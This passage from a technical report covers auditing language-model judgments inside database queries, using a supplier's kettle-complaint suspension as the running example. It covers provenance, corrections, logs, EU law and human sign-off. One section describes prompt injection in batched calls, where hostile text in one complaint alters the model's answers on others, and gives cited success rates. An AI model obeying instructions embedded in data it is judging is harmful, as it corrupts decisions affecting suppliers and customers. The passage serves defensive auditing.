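\text{B:}\quad & s_2\cdot v\cdot c_3\cdot m_3=\min(2,2,1,2)=1.
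\end{aligned}
$$

The polynomial for a suspension is a sum with one term for each group of three hazard complaints, so the suspension has the level of the supplier's third most trusted complaint. If a supplier has three complaints from verified buyers and 40 anonymous ones, its suspension still has level 2. If it has only three complaints and one is anonymous, the suspension has level 1, and the company could require a person to approve it.

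A trust level describes a source, not the truth of what it wrote. A rival can buy a kettle and become a verified buyer.

### When complaints share a call

Now suppose the company puts all three complaints into one model call to save money. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) classified tweets with eight models and found that putting many tweets in each prompt cut costs by more than 80%. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt.

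But the model reads all three texts when it answers about c1, so whoever wrote c3 can affect that answer. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, put a hostile instruction into one question in a group of five and measured how often it altered the answers. The average success rate ranged from 63% to 97% across seven models of that time, and was nearly as high in groups of ten. Telling the model to treat each question separately cut the rate to below 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but helped much less with small open models. Safety training gave only partial protection when the inserted text was hate speech, with GPT-4o's rate falling from over 90% to 31%, and it may not help when a complaint steers the model in polite language.

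Answers can also affect each other without any attack. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge the same 2,000 items in random groups of 25, then regrouped the items and repeated the test. Regrouping changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, while rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after regrouping. Overall agreement with human labels hardly moved, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Grouping can therefore look safe in an accuracy test like that of Pipal and colleagues and still decide whether Northgate keeps its contract. On the clearer question of whether a review gave at least four stars, regrouping changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

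The provenance of each judgment must therefore include every complaint in the call. In the polynomials, m1 becomes m1·c1·c2·c3, and likewise for m2 and m3. Supplier A's formula is now

$$s_1\cdot v\cdot c_1c_2c_3\cdot(c_1m_1+c_2m_2)=\min(2,\,2,\,1,\,2)=1.$$

Both complaints about A came from verified buyers, but A falls to level 1 because an anonymous author could have influenced both judgments. The auditor would be justified in leaving c3 out only if they could show that it had no effect, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes precise tracking through a language model as an unsolved problem. Security researchers apply the same cautious rule to AI agents. In *SPA* (2026), for example, a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, so passing the content through a model cannot make it look safe.

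There is a trap in computing this with SQL. If the supplier query joined each judgment to all the complaints in its call, it would get three rows per judgment. Merging those rows counts as addition, so the query would take the highest level instead of the lowest. The company should work out the level of each call separately and give that level to every judgment from the call:

```sql
SELECT j.call_id, MIN(c.trust_level) AS call_level
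FROM judgments AS j
JOIN complaints AS c ON c.complaint_id = j.row_id
                    AND c.row_version = j.row_version
GROUP BY j.call_id;
```

The cautious rule can make trust levels nearly useless. If 5% of complaints are anonymous and the company sends complaints in random groups of 25, about 72% of the calls will contain an anonymous complaint and fall to level 1. Sorting the complaints by trust level before grouping them avoids this at almost no extra cost. A verified buyer's complaint can still affect how the model judges others in the same group, so Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items alone. This costs more, but much of the extra cost disappears if the provider charges less for the instructions that every call repeats.

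### Checks, and what each one misses

The most direct check is to rerun influential complaints alone, starting with those that could reverse a suspension by themselves. If c1 still gets a "yes", its new judgment no longer depends on c3, and A returns to level 2. A different answer doesn't prove manipulation, since Xie and Alanwar found that 11% to 20% of decisions differed between random groups and single calls. Reordering the same group and taking a majority vote is a poor substitute, because more than half of the changes between groups remained after nine orderings. Rerunning a complaint alone misses text that steers that complaint's own judgment, because the text is still in the prompt. Rerunning only the "yes" judgments also misses hostile text that changed the judgments on other people's complaints to "no".

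Test rows can catch some of this text. The company adds one or two invented complaints with known answers to each call, such as a report of a burning toaster and a thank-you note, and removes them before counting. If a hostile text changes each of the other answers in its call independently with probability 0.7, one test row will reveal it 70% of the time and two will reveal it 91% of the time. A weak attack may not change the answers to obvious test rows, while the answers to borderline ones will sometimes change without an attack. Neither kind will detect text that affects only its own judgment or only complaints about one supplier.

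An auditor can also look for suspensions that depend on a few new sources. Karvounarakis and colleagues point out that provenance can show when apparently separate reports share an origin. This query finds suspended suppliers with hazard complaints from fewer than three established accounts:

```sql
SELECT s.supplier
FROM hazards AS h
JOIN complaints AS c ON c.complaint_id = h.complaint_id
JOIN shipments  AS s ON s.shipment_id = h.shipment_id
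LEFT JOIN accounts AS a ON a.account_id = c.account_id
GROUP BY s.supplier
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3
   AND COUNT(DISTINCT CASE
         WHEN a.opened < c.received - INTERVAL '90 days'
         THEN a.account_id END) < 3;
```

This check doesn't depend on the model or the wording, so it also finds ordinary fake complaints. It misses a rival who opened accounts a year in advance, and it will flag an honest supplier whose first product attracted mostly new customers.

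When a passage looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat the earlier deletion test by removing the passage and checking whether the answer changes. A change from "yes" to "no" shows that the passage affected the answer, but deleting "the lid came off in my hand" from an honest complaint would have the same effect. A person still has to decide whether the passage describes the product or was written to steer the model. The test also misses complaints with two steering passages if either is enough to produce the "yes", because deleting one leaves the other in place.

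### Manipulation from inside

An employee could end Northgate's suspension without writing a complaint. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 would turn the kettle judgment into a "no", and none of the complaints would look unusual. The employee could also reword the prompt so that overheating no longer counts, or edit the stored value of 0.56.

Versioned prompts make such changes visible. Martins (2026), in *Prompt as a Data Type*, notes that prompts are usually kept outside the database, so it can't manage them. The proposed system, PromptDB, stores them as values in tables, with details of the model and the task. The company can get much of the benefit from its `versions` table if every change to a prompt or cut-off adds a row and nobody overwrites the old one. This history doesn't show why someone made a change, and a plausible rewording could still favour one supplier.

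Separating permissions makes it harder for one person to act alone. One employee proposes a new prompt and another approves it. The account that runs the filter can add judgments but can't alter or delete them, and analysts can only read them. These rules don't stop two people from working together, and a database administrator can usually get around them.

ProvSQL can record who deleted a row, when, and with what query. It keeps the deleted row and changes its annotation from x to x ⊖ d, where d stands for the deletion. Setting d to 0 shows what the results would have been if nobody had deleted the row. But ProvSQL stores these records in ordinary tables, so an administrator could edit them.

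A tamper-evident log is designed for that case. Each new entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,r_i).$$

Here r is the new record and H is the hash function. If someone changes 0.56 to 0.46, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch in the next entry, and so on to the end of the log. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should send the latest hash every day to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an external auditor. Anyone can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the hash that was sent. The company should log a keyed hash of a customer's text instead of the text itself, so that it can delete the text later without breaking the chain.

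The chain protects entries only once they are in the log, so it can't expose a false probability that an insider recorded at the start or a call that never reached the log. Comparing the log with the model provider's usage records can reveal missing calls, because the company's staff normally can't edit those records.

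## Correcting a wrong judgment and answering for it

Suppose a reviewer rereads complaint 4417, checks the kettle's manual and decides that a hot outer wall is normal for this product. The model's "yes" was wrong, and it is the reason for Northgate's suspension. The company now has to mark the judgment as overturned, recompute the results that used it, find the decisions that relied on those results, and tell the people affected.

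### Overturning a judgment without erasing it

The quickest repair would be to change "yes" to "no" in the judgment table. But then nobody could later see why the company had suspended Northgate, and the change would break the chain of hashes that protects the log. The reviewer should instead add a row to a separate `corrections` table, with the new answer, the reason, the reviewer's name and the time. Later queries read from a view, which is a stored query that people can use like a table:

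```sql
CREATE VIEW current_judgments AS
SELECT j.judgment_id, j.query_id, j.row_id, j.row_version,
       COALESCE(
         (SELECT c.new_answer
          FROM corrections AS c
          WHERE c.judgment_id = j.judgment_id
          ORDER BY c.corrected_at DESC
          LIMIT 1),
         j.parsed_answer) AS answer
FROM judgments AS j;
```

The view returns the latest correction if there is one, and the model's answer otherwise. Estimates of the model's error rate should still use `parsed_answer`, because corrected answers would make the model look more accurate than it is.

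One mistake can affect several rows. If a cache reused the kettle judgment for other complaints, the `reused_from` column lists them, and each needs its own check. If the prompt caused the mistake, the company should run a corrected prompt as a new version instead of fixing the answers one at a time.

### Setting a variable to zero

To find out which results change, the company can use deletion propagation, the method shown earlier for withdrawing a judgment. It sets the overturned judgment's variable to 0 in the stored polynomials and re-evaluates them without calling the model. According to *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011), the theory's inventors developed it partly to track deletions, as well as trust, in a data-sharing system called Orchestra.

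*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) formalizes the rule as the Deletion Property. Setting the variables of deleted rows to 0 must give the same formula as running the query on a database without those rows. The usual polynomials have this property because the formula is a sum with one product for each way of deriving the result. Each product that includes a deleted row becomes 0, which leaves exactly the derivations that are possible without those rows.

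In a large database, finding the formulas to re-evaluate could take longer than re-evaluating them. *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?* (2020) solves this with an index that links each input to the results whose formulas contain it. After a deletion, the system looks up those results, re-evaluates only them, and removes a result only if every term in its formula has become 0. In one example about links between researchers, an answer survives a deletion because five other facts also lead to it.

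### Three corrections

| Overturned judgment | Formula afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| m1, one of supplier A's two "yes" answers | s1·v·(0 + c2·m2) | A stays on the hazard list |
| m4, one of supplier C's three "yes" answers | v·0·m5·m6 = 0 | C's suspension ends |
| m12, the "no" about supplier E's smoking toaster | s5·v·c12·m12, with m12 now 1 | E joins the hazard list |

The first correction leaves the list as it was, but the reviewer shouldn't close the case yet. A's count has fallen from 2 to 1, and its listing now depends entirely on m2. The same model and prompt produced both judgments, so the error in m1 is also evidence against m2. In the earlier example of partly shared errors, the model applied the intended definition with probability 0.9, and each "yes" was then right with probability 8/9. Before the review, m2 had an 80% chance of being right. Once the reviewer knows that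 m1 was wrong, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.9\times\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{8}{9}}{0.9\times\frac{1}{9}+0.1}\approx 0.44.$$

So A's listing is now more likely to be wrong than right, although the dashboard's list has not changed. The reviewer should read the second complaint next.

Overturning either of supplier C's other two judgments would also end its suspension, and Northgate's ends in the same way.

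The third correction takes more work. If the company stored formulas only for "yes" judgments, there is no m12 to set to 1. Even if it kept variables for the "no" judgments, the tables that later queries wrote contain no row for E. The company therefore has to rerun the queries in dependency order, starting with the one that creates `hazards`. If a later step is also semantic, such as a map that picks a category for each hazard, the new row needs a new model call, whose answer could be wrong too.

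### When setting a variable to zero is not enough

Overturning supplier B's only "yes" also adds B to the list of clean suppliers. The company can see this from the formula with monus, but only if it stored B's formula while B had no visible row on that list.

A formula with paired variables can give a wrong answer if a correction turns one variable off without turning the other on. Grädel and Tannen describe a statement about a small network that stays true after two links disappear, although setting the two links' variables to 0 turns its whole formula into 0. The same error can affect the claim that no complaint mentions a fire. Suppose the model decided that only complaint 2 mentions a fire, and the system replaced the variable for "complaint 2 does not mention a fire" with 0. If a reviewer overturns that judgment, the claim becomes true, but the stored formula stays at 0 because it no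 longer has that variable to turn back on. The company should therefore keep the version with both variables in each pair, and turn one on whenever it turns the other off.

Deletion propagation also can't rewrite text. If a model summarized all 1,200 hazard complaints, overturning one judgment shows that the summary used a complaint it shouldn't have, but not what the model would have written without it. Amsterdamer and colleagues point out that the result of a deletion may not match any real run of the workflow. To correct the summary, the company has to call the model again.

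### Decisions already taken

Recomputing the dashboard removes the red mark, but by then the purchasing system may have cancelled orders. Each time that system suspends a supplier, it should write a row to a `decisions` table and link it to the judgments behind the decision. The company can then look up everything that relied on the kettle:

```sql
SELECT d.decision_id, d.supplier, d.action, d.taken_at
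FROM decisions AS d
JOIN decision_judgments AS dj ON dj.decision_id = d.decision_id
WHERE dj.judgment_id = 88017;
```

The company should evaluate the formula with the data from the day of the decision as well as with today's data. Suppose it suspended Northgate on 1 December, and a new complaint about a kettle that really did catch fire arrived on 8 December. Northgate has three hazard complaints in today's data, so the suspension stands, but it had only two in the data from 1 December, so the company had no grounds under its own rule for the first seven days. It may owe Northgate compensation for orders cancelled that week.

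The letter to Northgate should give the date and effect of the suspension, describe the complaint without naming the customer, and explain that a model judged it a hazard and a person has since disagreed. It should also name someone to contact about losses.

Customers should be the first to hear about a wrong "no". If supplier E's toasters smoke, warning their owners is more urgent than correcting a supplier count.

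### Where repair stops

The company can correct the tables in its database, but not a file that a buyer downloaded last week or a figure someone pasted into an email. A record of exports would at least show who received the old results and when. If the exported file includes judgment numbers, the recipient can check them against the list of corrections. Without those numbers, the company can only send every recipient a new file and ask them to delete the old one.

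Some decisions can't be reversed. Northgate may have dismissed staff after losing its orders, or another supplier may have signed a two-year contract for the same goods. Delays in correcting a mistake make this worse, so the company could hold each automatic suspension for a day before it takes effect while a person reads the complaints. But waiting could harm people if the goods really are dangerous.

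Setting a variable to 0 also does not correct a model that was trained on the judgments. Suppose the company used its 10,000 answers to train a cheaper hazard model. About 504 of the labels were wrong, and the new model may have learned the errors, especially if they followed a pattern such as treating any mention of heat as a hazard. The company would have to correct the labels, train the model again and recheck the judgments that the old version made. It can do this only if it recorded which judgments went into which training set.

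### Which legal duties apply in December 2026

The main European rules on keeping AI records don't apply yet. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to follow. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

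*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The article doesn't explicitly require other systems to record every judgment. An hourly usage total might be enough for some of them, but it couldn't show which applicant a recruitment filter had wrongly rejected.

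Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) shows that providers, who develop a system or have it developed, must keep the logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and data protection law can change the period. Six months is a weak standard for an audit because disputes like the one over Robodebt can take years.

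The hazard filter would probably not be high-risk even in 2028, because judging complaints about kettles isn't one of the listed uses. A filter that sorts résumés would usually be high-risk. The Act has an exception for narrow procedural tasks, and one of its recitals gives classifying incoming documents into categories as an example. The exception could cover a filter that sorts applications by language, but not one that evaluates the applicants themselves, because it excludes profiling. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems.

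Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether a reworded prompt or a new model counts as a significant change. A `versions` table would at least show when each change happened.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply to the hazard filter. The company must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate and use the filter, but doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Telling dashboard readers that a model made the hazard judgments would be a sensible start. The 2026 regulation also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

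In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, published its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, mainly for the largest international banks. Under the principles, banks should document how they combine risk data, reconcile it with its sources and keep a dictionary so that everyone uses the same definitions. The principles predate language models and aren't law, but supervisors use them to assess banks. If a bank used a model to pick out loan files that showed signs of trouble, and the total went into a risk report, the bank would have to document the model's filtering step too. A prompt such as "Is this loan risky?" would fit poorly with the dictionary because it doesn't define "risky".

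### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions. This right applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. In most cases where the GDPR permits such decisions, the person can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

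The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, explains what such a person can demand. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and other people's scores.

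The judges held that the woman Dun & Bradstreet had assessed had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company had used one assessment and described another, it had to explain the difference.

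A provenance polynomial can help an auditor prepare an explanation, but it wouldn't be an adequate one by itself. The company might instead tell a rejected applicant that the filter looked for two years of police work, that the model didn't count a job as a compliance officer toward this, and that two years as a police officer would have produced a "yes". To support the last statement, the company would have to make that change to the résumé and run the filter on it several times. The model's own explanation isn't a reliable substitute for this test.

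Claiming a trade secret only partly protects a company from having to disclose information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person can see.

These rules may still apply to a filter even if a person later signs off on the result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court treated a credit score as an automated decision because a third party "draws strongly" on it. A résumé filter inside one company is a different situation, but the argument may be even stronger there, because if recruiters see only the applicants who passed, the filter alone determines who is rejected.

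The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems in Annex III, so it can apply even when a person made the final decision. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so formally the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, and the exemption for existing systems seems to leave Article 86 little or nothing to cover before December 2027. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much the right adds to the GDPR but concludes that it could still be useful.

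| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Hazard filter | Résumé filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | No | Probably never | Usually, from December 2027 if new or significantly changed |
| AI Act, explanation | Formally, with little effect yet | Probably never | As above |
| GDPR, explanation | Yes | Not for a company like Northgate, perhaps for a sole trader | Yes, if the filter in effect decides |
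| Basel principles | Yes, for large banks | No | Only if its results feed a bank's risk data |

Northgate has no right to an explanation under the GDPR because the law protects people, not companies. It would have to rely on its contract, so a supplier in its position should ask for a clause that requires reasons for any suspension.

### Who should answer for the judgment

The analyst wrote "safety hazard" without defining it and accepted a cut-off of 0.5. The owner of the `hazards` table did not preserve the probabilities. The buyer saw a red mark and had no reason to suspect that the kettle was a borderline case. The vendor's model gave an uncertain answer to an ambiguous question, but the vendor had no say in the rule of three.

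Northgate shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. The company chose the model and let its answers trigger supplier suspensions, so the company should answer to Northgate. The judge in the humanities grants case reasoned much the same way about the government and ChatGPT.

Inside the company, the people who can prevent or repair an error should be responsible for it. The prompt's author should answer for the definition and for testing it. The table's owner is best placed to run repairs, because they can see both the judgments and the queries that use them. It would be unfair to blame the dashboard's reader for a judgment the dashboard concealed, but a reader who can open the three complaints and never does is partly responsible. The vendor should answer for changing a model without notice and for making false claims about its accuracy, and the contract should cover both.

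This arrangement gives everyone a partial excuse for a wrong judgment. In the grants case, one official's name was on the letters, but someone else had written the prompt. Each rule that triggers an automatic decision should therefore have one owner, who can switch it off and whose name appears in the `decisions` table.

The AI Act may also give the company more responsibility than it expects. Its definition of a provider includes an organisation that puts a system into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the organisation's own use. If an analyst builds a résumé filter from a vendor's general SQL function, the company has turned a general tool into a recruitment system, and could therefore be the provider of that high-risk system as well as its deployer.

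### What human sign-off can catch

Many companies would respond to the kettle mistake by requiring a person to approve every suspension. If the reviewer sees only "Northgate, 3 hazard complaints, suspend", they can catch almost no mistakes, because the screen looks the same whether the kettle judgment is right or wrong. They might notice an absurd result, such as 500 hazard complaints about a supplier with 20 shipments.

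In the grants case, the agency's acting head also read ChatGPT's reasons and objected to some, but the two men running the review rejected these objections. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to overrule the model as well as enough information to find its mistakes.

Even a reviewer with all the evidence can be swayed by seeing the model's answer first. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Scoring a mammogram is harder than reading a complaint about a kettle, so these figures may not apply to the hazard filter. But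 the person approving Northgate's suspension sees less of the evidence than the radiologists, who had the full images.

The case for sign-off is strongest when the reviewer reads the source and has few decisions to review. The reviewer may remember something that isn't in any complaint, such as that the supplier replaced a faulty part last month. Sign-off also gives the supplier someone to argue with. But a routine signature can make a decision look checked when nobody has read anything, and it may discourage the company from paying for a proper audit sample. Reviewing suspensions also never uncovers cases where the model wrongly answered "no".

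As with the audit sample, reviewers should record their own answer before they see the model's. The company can also measure how often sign-off catches errors by mixing in judgments it knows are wrong and holding suspensions until the test ends. If reviewers catch only 6 of 20, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. In that case, the company should treat the signature as a record of who approved the suspension and rely on other checks to find errors.
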